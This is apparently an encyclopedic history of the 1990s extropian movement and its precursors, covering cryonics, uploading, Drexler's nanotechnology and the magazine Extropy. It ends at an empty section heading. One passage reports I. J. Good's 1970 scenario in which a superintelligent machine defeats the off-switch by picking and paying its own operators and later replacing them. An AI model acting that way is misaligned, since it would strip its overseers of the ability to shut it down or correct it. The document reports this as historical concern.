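# The Extropian Movement and 1990s Transhumanist Futurology

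## Transhumanist ideas before 1988

The extropians were a small, mostly Californian movement of the late 1980s and 1990s. They wanted to abolish ageing, redesign the human mind and spread intelligence through space without limit. The philosopher Max More, who had come to California from Britain, wrote their principles and co-founded their magazine, *Extropy*, which first appeared in 1988. An email discussion list and the Extropy Institute followed in the early 1990s.

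The movement matters to the history of thought about humanity's long-term future largely because of who argued on its email list. The economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky all wrote there before they were known, on subjects that were discussed in few other places. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, observed that academics had mostly left the prospect of runaway machine intelligence to internet forums, popular books and independent workshops. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, admits that the quality of postings on the email lists varied ("putting it mildly") but thinks, as a participant, that the best were well ahead of the printed books and journals. The extropians had inherited most of the ideas they discussed.

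### The basic terms

Entropy is a physical quantity that measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts would look the same from outside. In an isolated system it practically never falls, which is why hot coffee cools and never reheats itself. Extropy is More's metaphorical opposite of entropy, a word he used for a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity to improve. It is not a physical quantity and cannot be measured. An extropian is someone who accepts the aims in More's *Extropian Principles*.

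Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. Extropianism is one form of it. A posthuman is a being, descended or built from humans, whose capacities far exceed those of any present human.

Early transhumanists placed much of their hope in two technologies, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics means preserving legally dead people at very low temperature so that later technology might revive them. Robert Ettinger launched the idea in a book in the early 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is manufacturing by machines that place molecules one by one. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed it at book length in 1986, but no one has yet built such machines in the general-purpose form he described.

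Uploading means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Bostrom divides this into three steps: scanning a particular brain in enough detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and running the network on a powerful computer. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive this.

The Singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast to foresee. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in a related way in 1958, when recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, and the novelist Vernor Vinge gave it its present sense in the 1980s. Writers have never fully agreed on its meaning. Chalmers notes that some apply it to any accelerating and unpredictable technical change, and others to speed and intelligence literally diverging to infinity. He reserves it for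 the process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines.

### Huxley, FM-2030, Leary and Los Angeles

The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement, and its first well-known user, Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, meant something milder by it. According to *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025), he sketched a "new religion for the future" in February 1951, named it transhumanism, lectured on it that year and published it in a collection of essays in 1957. The French article *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) rejects the common claim that he used the word in 1927 and identifies an earlier user, the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall, in 1940. Huxley may have picked up the word from Lighthall.

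Huxley's essay *Transhumanism* compares humanity to a man made managing director of evolution, a job he didn't apply for and can't resign. The job is to realize human possibilities as fully as possible, and Huxley thought nearly everyone lived far below capacity. His remedies were better education, less ugly towns, a science of personality, and techniques of spiritual development that ordinary people could learn much as they learn tennis. The essay doesn't discuss computers or the abolition of death. Huxley wanted "man remaining man, but transcending himself", whereas the extropians were willing to stop being human. He also wanted a concerted policy to halt population growth and asked for "quality of people, not mere quantity", a phrase that should be read in light of his decades of support for eugenics.

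Dunér's working hypothesis is that transhumanism took shape in Huxley's mind and only later became a vision that many people shared. Yet she notes that present-day transhumanists seldom discuss him at length. The extropians seem to have taken little from him beyond the name and the idea that a species might take charge of its own evolution. Their views on growth and resources were nearly the opposite of his.

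A closer model was F. M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-American writer born in 1930 who changed his name to FM-2030. The number marked the year of his hundredth birthday, which he expected to live to see. A blurb in his book *Are You a Transhuman?* (FM-2030, 1989) quotes his prediction that by then "we will be ageless". According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of transhumanism*, by 1966 he was outlining an evolutionary future for humanity in his classes at the New School for Social Research in New York. Three books followed in the 1970s, *Optimism One*, *Up-Wingers* and *Telespheres*. The slogan of *Up-Wingers* was "Neither Right nor Left — I am Up", according to *The Future Takes Forever*, an essay on his career in the magazine Bidoun.

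FM-2030's optimism rested on his claim, made in books and in opinion pieces for the New York Times, that genetics, new energy sources, computing and communications would make every necessary resource abundant. His biography in SNAC, a catalogue of historical records, summarizes the message as one of limitless raw materials. He was answering social critics of the period, who described industrial society as alienating, and the many environmentalists who thought it was running out of materials. If he was right, there would be no reason to quarrel over how to divide scarce goods, or to object that a world without death would become overcrowded. But his claim was a forecast, and naming promising technologies doesn't establish how cheap they will become or when.

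FM-2030 also gave the movement its idea of the "transhuman" as a transitional human. The signs he listed included prostheses, plastic surgery, constant telecommunication, frequent travel, test-tube conception and the rejection of religion and traditional family values. Bostrom rightly objects that nobody explained why such traits bring anyone nearer to posthumanity. The attitude behind the list did last. "I am not who I was 10 years ago," FM-2030 told the Los Angeles Times (1989) when asked about his name, and Max More, born Max O'Connor, soon changed his own name for much the same reason. FM-2030 died in 2000 and was placed in cryonic suspension.

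Timothy Leary, a psychologist whom Harvard had dismissed in 1963, reached similar ideas by a different route. He had become the most famous advocate of LSD in America, and in the 1970s he proposed a programme called SMI²LE, which stood for space migration, higher intelligence (the squared I) and life extension. The goals support one another, since people who stopped dying would need somewhere to go, and going there would take long lives and better minds. They are nearly the same as the three extropian aims, but Leary's means were different. *Exo-Psychology* (1977) presented the programme as the next stage in the evolution of the nervous system, which it divided into eight "circuits", and offered little that an engineer could have tried to build.

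In those decades, people interested in cryonics, space colonies, longer life or science fiction mostly belonged to separate clubs. Bostrom describes them as isolated from one another and without a common worldview; some were serious scientists, and others were building rockets in their backyards. They mixed in Los Angeles, where, according to Timelines Wiki, self-declared transhumanists first met at the University of California in the 1980s. Max More moved to the city late in the decade, after a degree at Oxford, to study for a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California. He found an audience there that already believed most of the ideas that transhumanism would combine.

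### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument about machines came from outside these circles. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began from the startling premise that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The core of his reasoning takes only a few lines. With one step that Chalmers makes explicit, the third, it runs:

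1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine designs machines better than any human can.
3. Humans designed it. A better designer than they are can therefore produce something more intelligent than anything they could produce, and that includes the machine itself.
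4. The new machine is in the same position with respect to its own successor, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence falls far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make.

Chalmers takes the argument seriously but notes that it assumes intelligence can be compared across very different systems. Its third step establishes only a capacity, which might go unused if a war interrupted the sequence or the designers, human or artificial, preferred to stop. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters" and claims only that superintelligence will follow if there are none.

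Good's few lines also don't show that the gains would stay large enough to produce an explosion. A series of improvements can continue forever and still add up to little. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach twice the first.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff added a separate argument about speed in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and human-level machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits make that impossible, but as Chalmers remarks, human brains are probably nowhere near those limits, so even a finite number of doublings could produce machines that far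 surpass people.

Good expected his machine before the year 2000 but was less sure that it would be friendly. His sentence about the last invention added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Bostrom and Chalmers both quote the passage but leave out this condition. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by lukeprog (2012), the pen name of Luke Muehlhauser, collects early statements on the subject, which show that Good held this worry for years. In 1959 he had already written that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he responded to the suggestion that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men with no fear for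 their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the problem and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

The basic worry about superintelligent machines was in print long before the extropian movement began. Any claim that later thinking about AI risk came from the movement must therefore be about something more specific than that worry.

### Moravec's transfer of a mind

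If Good was right, people would become spectators. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, found that prospect intolerable and proposed an alternative in *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) argued that a long life loses much of its point if people must spend it listening to their machines explain discoveries in baby-talk. He thought the mind would have to leave the brain, because genetic engineering would not help enough when neurons switch less than a thousand times a second and protein is poor material for life in space.

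He imagined it as an operation on a patient who stays awake throughout:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays on the brain a hand full of microscopic instruments. They map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the signals passing among the neurons.
2. From these measurements, and a general knowledge of how brains work, the surgeon writes a program that models this one layer. A computer beside the table runs it on the same inputs that the living tissue receives, and the surgeon adjusts the program until its outputs match almost perfectly.
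3. The patient gets a button. While it is down, electrodes override the layer's own output and feed in the simulation's instead. The patient presses and releases it several times and should notice no difference.
4. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue, which no longer affects anything.
5. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and repeats the process on the next layer, until the skull is empty.
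6. When the surgeon lifts the hand away, the old body dies. After a moment of quiet and dark the patient wakes in a new one.

This thought experiment is persuasive because the procedure moves in small steps. Anyone who denies that the patient survives seems to have to say at which layer the patient stopped existing, even though the patient noticed nothing at any layer. But the button test checks only behaviour and report. A simulation that matched every output would also produce the words "I feel no difference", whether or not it felt anything. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued in the early 1980s that something could copy human behaviour exactly and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees with them about this kind of case. He holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the important inner aspects of mind.

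Identity is a harder problem because, as Moravec points out, the finished program can be copied, giving two or more thinking, feeling versions of the patient. In the ordinary sense of "same person", at most one of them can be the person who lay down on the table, and gradual replacement doesn't determine which one. This didn't trouble Moravec, who expected people to merge memories with their copies and with one another until "life, death, and identity" lost their present meaning.

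Moravec also estimated when computers would match the brain's computing power. The retina has a million output fibres, each carrying about ten results a second, and a computer needed at least 100 instructions to reproduce one result, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. He multiplied this by 10,000 for the whole brain, a compromise between its number of neurons (about 1,000 times the retina's) and its volume (100,000 times), and arrived at 10 trillion instructions a second. Computing power per dollar had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that level in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The estimate covers only raw computing power, not when the surgeon's hand or the knowledge of the brain required for the second step would be available.

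After the transfer, the patient could think a thousand times faster, keep backup copies against accidents and travel between planets as a laser signal. Moravec's story ends with a civilization spreading from the sun and "converting nonlife into mind", which is close to what the extropians later meant by expansion without limit. He knew that intelligent machines threatened human existence but still wanted to develop them quickly. In a passage from *Mind Children* that lukeprog reprints, he argues that sooner or later a deadly virus will appear, an asteroid will hit or the sun will expand, and that only a large and quickly growing culture has a chance of surviving such disasters indefinitely.

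### Two views of whose well-being counts

Moravec gives two reasons for haste. People alive now would like to live to see the future, and civilization needs to grow if it is to last. These reasons can conflict, and which one people then favor depends on whose well-being they think counts, a question Derek Parfit had examined in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway.

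Suppose 100 people live on an island, each with 40 good years left. A new drug would give each of them 400 good years instead, but there is a one-in-five chance that it would kill everyone and leave the island uninhabited forever. Testing would remove the danger but take longer than any of them has left. If the community survives, 10,000 more people will later live there for 400 good years each, whether or not the current islanders take the drug.

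On the person-affecting view, the islanders should take the drug now, because they can expect 0.8 × 100 × 400 = 32,000 good years between them, against 4,000 if they wait. The 10,000 future people don't count, because people who never exist lose nothing. On the total view, the islanders should wait. Taking the drug now has an expected value of 0.8 × (40,000 + 4,000,000) = 3,232,000 good years, while waiting has a value of 4,004,000, nearly all of it in lives that haven't begun.

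Both views have problems. Parfit showed that, on the total view, an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. The person-affecting view has trouble with any policy that changes who is born. If certain people could only have existed on a ruined planet, and their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say whom the ruin has harmed.

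## Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, 1964 to the 1990s

The islanders who had to choose between an untested drug and an early death could not wait for the drug to be tested. Cryonics would let them. Suppose they could freeze one another at death, and each then had a probability *p* of waking up with the tested drug ready. On the person-affecting view, this would raise the value of waiting from 4,000 good years to 4,000 + 40,000*p*. Taking the drug at once has an expected value of 32,000 good years, so waiting would be better only if *p* were above 0.7.

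The odds of revival depend on whether anyone will ever be able to repair a frozen brain. In the 1980s, cryonicists found a candidate repair technology in the molecular machines Eric Drexler proposed. The same people often backed both causes because cryonicists needed nanotechnology to make revival credible, and people who expected nanotechnology within a century or so had a reason to sign up for freezing in case they died before it came.

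### Ettinger's fact and assumption

Robert Ettinger taught physics in Michigan. According to the Cryonics Society, he spent years in hospital with a war wound and thought a good deal about mortality there. He circulated a short version of *The Prospect of Immortality* privately in 1962, and Doubleday published the full book in 1964. bheater's *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?* quotes the book's argument as "joining one established fact to one reasonable assumption". The established fact is that a body keeps indefinitely if kept cold enough. The assumption is that, if civilization lasts, medicine will eventually repair almost any damage, including damage from old age, the cause of death and the freezing itself.

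Evan Cooper had reached similar conclusions in a private manuscript of 1962. He soon started the first cryonics organization, according to Biostasis' *Ev Cooper's cryonics classic published online*. A Californian society froze the first patient, a retired psychology professor named James Bedford, in 1967. The society later ran out of money and let several other bodies thaw in a cemetery vault. Cryonics therefore depends not only on Ettinger's assumption about medicine but also on someone continuing to replenish the liquid nitrogen.

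Fred and Linda Chamberlain founded Alcor in California in 1972, and it became the best-known cryonics organization. Linda Chamberlain told VICE that she had expected to turn to dust until she read Ettinger's book as a student. In the book, Ettinger imagined "fabulous machines" that would restore tissue one molecule at a time, but he did not explain in detail how the repair would work. Most cryobiologists, who study life at low temperatures, thought the damage from freezing was permanent.

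### Drexler's repair machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described what such machines might be. The basic device would be the assembler, a programmable machine much smaller than a bacterium, with arms that hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points. His main evidence that assemblers are possible was that cells already contain something like them, ribosomes, which join amino acids into proteins in the order specified by a strand of RNA. He expected engineers to use proteins to build crude tools, then use those tools to build machines of tougher materials.

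Drexler presented molecular nanotechnology to cryonicists in *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (1985), a talk at a life-extension festival at Lake Tahoe. He told them that he had started from engineering, not from a wish to live forever. The historian McCray (2012) describes nanotechnology, space colonies and life extension as parts of a Californian reaction against the 1970s idea of limits.

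In the "biostasis" chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that doctors today need only preserve the patient, leaving doctors in the future to reverse the preservation. In his view the body matters little, since future medicine could grow new organs, but the brain has to keep the structures that hold memory and personality. He held that long-term memory consists of lasting changes in the proteins and synapses of nerve cells, which don't vanish when the heart stops. Biologists could already preserve such structures well enough to study them under an electron microscope by pumping in glutaraldehyde, which links neighbouring proteins together. Drexler proposed also replacing much of the water with other chemicals, so that the tissue would vitrify, or turn to glass instead of freezing, when cooled. Repair machines would later remove the glass and the added links between proteins, mend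 each cell and restart it.

Drexler thought cryobiologists were the wrong people to ask about repair because it was a question of molecular engineering, so he asked two MIT professors instead. The biochemist Gene Brown agreed that artificial molecular machines might one day separate and repair cross-linked proteins, and the neuroanatomist Walle Nauta agreed that long-term memory probably shows up in the number and distribution of proteins in neurons. Drexler had kept medicine out of both conversations to avoid an emotional reaction, so neither man endorsed the conclusion he drew from their answers.

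### Merkle's definition of death

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, developed the idea into a criterion for death and a calculation. He published "The Molecular Repair of the Brain" in Alcor's magazine *Cryonics* in 1989 and revised it over the next few years. Merkle (1994) starts by noting that doctors keep changing their definition of death as they learn to revive people they would once have given up on. He wanted a definition that new technology could not overturn. By his information-theoretic criterion, a person is dead only when the brain structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could, even in principle, infer their original state.

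Merkle compares cremation to burning a computer's disk and stirring the ashes, which destroys the files. A computer that merely falls from a seventh-floor window stops working, but its files may still be on the disk.

No one can yet apply the criterion. A doctor can check for a heartbeat, but there is no test for whether a future technology could infer a memory from a damaged synapse. Merkle admits that the results of a proper trial of cryonics would come far too late for the people who need them, so he argues from indirect evidence.

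Some of Merkle's evidence concerns the hours after the heart stops. He cites an experiment in which the researcher Hossmann cut off the blood supply to the brains of 143 cats for an hour at body temperature. Spontaneous electrical activity returned in half of them, and one cat lived for a year with only minor damage. Merkle also notes that ice in slowly cooled tissue forms outside the cells and draws water out of them, so they shrink rather than burst. Brain tissue had recovered some function after as much as 60% of its liquid turned to ice. Alcor was pumping in enough glycerol, a kind of antifreeze, to keep the frozen share below 40% if the glycerol reached the tissue.

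He also points out that human long-term memory seems to hold only about 10⁹ bits, while the brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ synapses, or a million for every bit. Such redundancy would protect memories against scattered losses, but much less against damage that affected every synapse in the same way.

### The cost of repairing a brain

Merkle's calculation asks whether molecule-by-molecule repair would need absurd quantities of machinery, time or computing. It assumes that assemblers exist.

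1. A brain weighing about 1,400 grams contains roughly 1.2 × 10²¹ protein molecules and 2 × 10²³ lipids, the fatty molecules that make up cell membranes. Merkle handles the water in bulk.
2. A ribosome takes about 10 seconds to build a protein. He allows a repair device ten times as long, 100 seconds, to analyse, repair and move one. A typical lipid has a hundredth of the mass, so it gets one second.
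3. The total work is (1.2 × 10²¹ × 100) + (2 × 10²³ × 1) = 3.2 × 10²³ device-seconds.
4. If the job may take 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, it needs 3.2 × 10¹⁵ devices.
5. At between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ atomic mass units each, the devices weigh 5.3 to 53 grams altogether, at most about 4% of the brain's own weight.
6. A description of the position and type of every major molecule takes around 10²⁵ bits. Merkle budgets 10¹⁵ joules for computing, which he expected future solar power to supply for under $10,000. At 10⁻²² joules per logic operation, that buys 10³⁷ operations, or a trillion for each bit.

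Performing 10³⁷ operations for one patient over three years would take the raw computing power of about ten trillion human brains. The energy figure is optimistic. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, thirty times Merkle's allowance for an operation, so his computer would have to do nearly all its work without erasing anything. He knew this and cited designs for such "reversible" computers.

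In the simplest version of the repair, machines split the frozen brain into ever smaller pieces, record where each molecule was and store the molecules. Software then edits the record until it describes a healthy brain, and machines build that brain from the stored molecules. Merkle doubted that anyone would do it this way. He chose the method because it is easy to analyse, and because even a clumsy method, if it worked, would show that cryonics can work.

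Merkle's numbers for the machinery leave plenty of room for error. Even if he were wrong by a factor of 10,000, the devices would weigh half a tonne, and they would sit outside the patient anyway. The editing is the weak point, because Merkle shows how many operations the software could perform but has no algorithm for inferring the healthy structure from the damaged one. A trillion operations per bit won't help if the damaged structure is compatible with many healthy ones.

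The most searching early criticism came from Fahy (1991), a cryobiologist who took the idea seriously. In *Molecular Repair of the Brain*, he objected that chemical reactions need energy that molecules normally get from heat, and that hardly any is available at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Machines would have to slam or squeeze molecules together, and Fahy could not see how the machines would hold on to them. He added that a healthy brain can't exist at −196 °C. A repaired cell full of ordinary water would freeze during warming, and Merkle's idea of preventing this by warming the brain within a microsecond might make the tissue expand at 18,000 kilometres an hour.

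Merkle replied, in a response printed with Fahy's critique, that chemists already know of molecules, called radicals, that react with almost no added energy. Radicals are useless in a flask because they react with whatever they touch, but a machine that controls what they touch could use them even near absolute zero. He saw no need to mend a cracked nerve fibre physically, because the repair is made in the record, as a word processor deletes a word without touching any paper. He also accepted Fahy's better idea for warming, which was to build antifreeze into the repaired brain and heat it slowly.

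These are good answers to the objections about chemistry and warming, but better machines would not solve another problem Fahy had raised. He argued that the more function a tissue has lost, the more structure it has probably lost, and the less likely it is that anyone can infer what was there before.

### Alcor, Dora Kent and the Foresight Institute

Max More was a cryonicist before he was an extropian. In 1986, while a student at Oxford, he helped found a British cryonics company, Mizar Limited, which later became Alcor UK. He ran Alcor from 2011 to 2020. Other extropians also made arrangements with Alcor, including Robin Hanson and the programmer Hal Finney, whom Alcor froze in 2014. FM-2030 is also preserved there.

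About the time More moved to California, Alcor was in serious legal trouble. In December 1987 Dora Kent, the 83-year-old mother of the life-extension promoter Saul Kent, died in Alcor's building in Riverside with no doctor present. The staff removed and froze her head. Cryonics theory offered a reason for this procedure, which sounded odd to the newspapers. Wowk (1988), in *Cell Repair Technology*, argued that a mature nanotechnology could reverse even the destruction of every tissue outside the brain.

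The county coroner found barbiturates in the rest of the body and suspected that the drugs had killed her. Alcor said its team had given them after death to protect the brain. In January 1988 officials raided the building to seize the head for an autopsy, but someone had moved it, and the staff would not say where. The police handcuffed several of them and later took computers and equipment. A court then barred the coroner from taking the head or disturbing Alcor's other patients, and prosecutors never brought charges.

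Merkle's criterion explains why people risked prison over this. The coroner considered the head evidence of how a woman had died, but Alcor's members believed she was a patient who might still be saved and that the autopsy would kill her.

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986 to prepare society for molecular machines, and it ran a series of research conferences on the subject. Its interests overlapped with Alcor's. On its cryonics page, the institute quotes the view that medicine will probably learn to reverse freezing injury, but concedes that nobody can prove this today. Merkle spoke and wrote for both nanotechnology and cryonics audiences, and later joined Alcor's board.

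### Grey goo and the leading force

Drexler also warned that the machines cryonicists hoped would rebuild their brains could build copies of themselves. In "Engines of Destruction", the chapter after his account of cosmic abundance, he wrote that artificial plants with leaves no better than 1980s solar cells could crowd out real plants. Tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Enthusiasts already called this the grey goo problem.

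Drexler was at least as worried about governments. Whoever built assemblers first, the "leading force" in his terms, could multiply its weapons in days. A state with assemblers and advanced AI would also no longer need workers or soldiers, and he thought a totalitarian state in that position might simply kill its people. Nanotechnology had now joined nuclear war as a possible cause of human extinction.

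Drexler expected a dangerous period because destructive replicators would be possible before defences against them. A destructive replicator is much simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system. He proposed several ways for the leading force to get through this period safely. It could make replicators that stop after a fixed number of copies or need an artificial "vitamin" to survive. It could hand out assemblers that make useful goods but can't be reprogrammed. For researchers, he imagined a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, which would burn its contents if anyone broke in. Such measures would remove most honest reasons for building assemblers independently, though they would only delay someone who wanted a weapon.

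Drexler thought the world would eventually need "active shields", swarms of defensive machines that hunt down dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt bacteria. He found biology encouraging, because defenders there have survived for a billion years with the advantage of fighting on home ground. He also expected automated engineering systems to work a million times faster than human engineers, so a one-year lead could yield a million years' worth of design work on shields.

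Drexler's plan depends heavily on who is in the lead. He asks his readers to pretend that "we", the good guys, make policy for the leading force, and he expects that force to use its temporary military superiority to stop rivals from catching up. He rejects a ban on research. If the democracies stopped by themselves, a more repressive state would get there first. A verifiable worldwide ban seems more promising to him, but nanotechnology and AI are harder to define than nuclear weapons, which need rare isotopes. Readers of *Engines of Creation* could conclude both that the technology might end life on Earth and that the right people should hurry to build it.

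Later work made accidental grey goo look less likely, though deliberate misuse remained a concern. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Freitas calculated that replicators eating the biosphere would give off a great deal of heat. Fast ones would therefore be easy to detect, while ones slow enough to add only about 4 °C to global temperatures would need some twenty months, which leaves time to respond. Drexler came to think that manufacturing didn't require free-roaming replicators. He argued this in a paper with Chris Phoenix, which the Foresight Institute announced in *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004).

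### Smalley's fingers

The hopes for frozen brains and the fears about goo both depend on assemblers being possible. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that they are not. He reasoned that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms at once, so an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them all. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, which would make them too fat to fit into the space. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

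Drexler and several colleagues replied that no one had proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule, somewhat like an enzyme, and move it to the right spot. In December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley. Smalley wrote that if assemblers worked like enzymes they would need water, and could make only the kinds of things living cells make. Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes were only proof that molecular machines can do chemistry. His own designs were dry and rigid, and controlled the position of molecules to prevent unwanted reactions. Smalley insisted that pressing two molecules together does not make them react as intended, and accused Drexler and his circle of frightening children.

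Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler did not advocate. But Smalley's demand for chemical detail was fair. Merkle could name a tool for pulling a chosen hydrogen atom off a surface and cite calculations that it should work, and experimenters have since moved single atoms by mechanical force with microscope tips. This work is still far from producing a machine that can build nearly anything.

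### Whether the patient survives repair

Even if the machines worked and a healthy person woke up with Dora Kent's memories, it would still be an open question whether she was Dora Kent. Merkle thought it absurd to worry about keeping the original atoms, since the body replaces its molecules all the time, but he offered to store and reuse them for anyone who cared. This doesn't quite settle the question, because although a watch that a jeweller takes apart and reassembles is usually the same watch, the record of a brain's structure could be used to build two brains as easily as one. Moravec's copies raise the same problem.

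More considered this kind of case in his doctoral dissertation, *The Diachronic Self* (1995). Following Parfit, he held that a person survives through psychological continuity, the chain of memories, intentions and traits that links earlier and later stages of a life, and need not keep the same matter. He also argued that someone whose brain has stopped but kept its structure is not yet dead in the final sense. On this view, a repaired patient has survived. If machines make two copies of the patient, Parfit's view was that there may be no deep answer to which is the original, and that each has what matters in survival.

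The information-theoretic criterion counts a person as alive whenever their memory and personality are recoverable, which assumes something like More's view. Someone who thinks that survival requires the continued existence of a particular living brain will disagree, and more information won't change their mind. Cryonicists have argued about this "copy problem" for years (Cryonics magazine, 2019), and it affects which kind of revival they want. Merkle (2018), in *Revival of Alcor Patients*, lists repair in place, scanning followed by physical reconstruction, and scanning followed by uploading. Repair in place requires the fewest philosophical assumptions from the patient, since the brain stays in one piece throughout.

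### Cryonics now

Alcor moved to Scottsdale, Arizona, in 1994. By the mid-2020s it had over a thousand living members, a small number after half a century of publicity. It also held more than 200 cryopreserved patients, none of whom has been revived.

Preservation improved around the turn of the century, when Alcor began to replace ordinary freezing with vitrification. Fahy, the critic of 1991, led a team that vitrified a rabbit's kidney, rewarmed it and transplanted it into a rabbit, where it kept the animal alive. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle cites this result, along with evidence that simple animals such as worms keep a memory through vitrification, and claims that no technical argument against cryonics survives even brief scrutiny. That claim is too strong, because a kidney can function without preserving anything like a memory, and a human brain is far bigger and harder to perfuse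 than a worm.

Patients whom the early organizations froze without vitrification are in a worse position than later ones. Some cryonicists compare a damaged brain to the charred scrolls of Herculaneum, which researchers have begun to read with scanners and software. Mike Darwin, Alcor's president for much of the 1980s, warns in *Decompacting Identity* (2026) that the comparison has crucial limits, particularly for these early patients.

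*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), a survey of 312 neuroscientists, is the best evidence on what neuroscientists think of the underlying theory. It found that 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and their strengths, as Drexler and Merkle had roughly assumed. Only 45.6% thought that a complete static snapshot of a brain, down to its individual molecules, would in principle be enough to recover a specific memory, and 32.1% disagreed. Many thought recordings of brain activity would also be needed.

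The survey also asked about preserving a brain with glutaraldehyde and then vitrifying it, a method that closely resembles Drexler's 1986 proposal. The median respondent gave a 41% probability that a brain successfully preserved in this way would still hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few were close to the median. The sample may be unrepresentative, because only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the other neuroscientists the researchers reached replied. One of the three authors works for a foundation that promotes biostasis.

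Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about a flawless procedure on a laboratory animal, and about some memories rather than a whole person, so even the optimistic cluster was not estimating the chances for Alcor's patients. A cryonics team usually has to wait for an old or very sick person to die, and the brain may have gone without oxygen for hours before the team can begin.

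## The magazine, the institute and the mailing list, 1988 to 2006

Max More, who then still called himself Max T. O'Connor, already had a contract with Alcor when he moved to Los Angeles. He was the first person in Europe to sign one, according to *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer* (McClellan, 1995). At the University of Southern California he met Tom W. Bell, another graduate student, who wrote as T. O. Morrow.

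Bell coined the word "extropy" in 1988, and in August or September of that year the two men published the first issue of a magazine called *Extropy*. They printed 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They later changed the magazine's subtitle from *Vaccine for Future Shock* to *Journal of Transhumanist Thought*.

### Seventeen issues of *Extropy*

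The founders wrote much of the early magazine themselves. O'Connor reviewed Moravec's *Mind Children* and wrote a column of nanotechnology news in issue 2, according to Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index of the articles. In issue 3, Bell described love as a contractual relation, while O'Connor described it as a sharing of values. Issue 4 included O'Connor's "What's Wrong With Death?" and "In Praise of the Devil", and issue 5 included his "Deep Anarchy".

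He took the name Max More with issue 6. He later told *Wired* that the name would remind him of his goal, "always to improve, never to be static" (quoted by James Hughes in *The Politics of Transhumanism*). Issue 6 also carried the first version of his "Extropian Principles".

Other writers soon joined them. Simon D. Levy's seven-part course on neural networks ran from issue 4 to issue 13. Robin Hanson first appeared in issue 8 with "Idea Futures", which proposed markets where people bet on disputed claims, so that the price of a bet shows how likely the traders think the claim is. Merkle wrote about uploading, Moravec wrote about time travel and computing, and the economist Julian Simon argued that scares over population and resources were mistaken. In issue 12 Drexler, Hanson and others debated "nanarchy", automated police and defence systems built with nanotechnology.

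Max More told McClellan that he published only what seemed to him scientifically possible, and that extropian ideas needed no new physics. Cryonics, uploading and neural networks meet that standard. The articles on traversable wormholes are harder to defend, because keeping a wormhole open long enough to cross would require matter with negative energy, which nobody knows how to make in bulk.

The last printed issue, number 17, came out in 1996. More announced in *Extropy Institute information* (1997), a sheet he posted to the mailing list, that the magazine would move to the web with number 18 in July. A three-issue subscription had cost Americans $13.

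### The Extropy Institute and its budget

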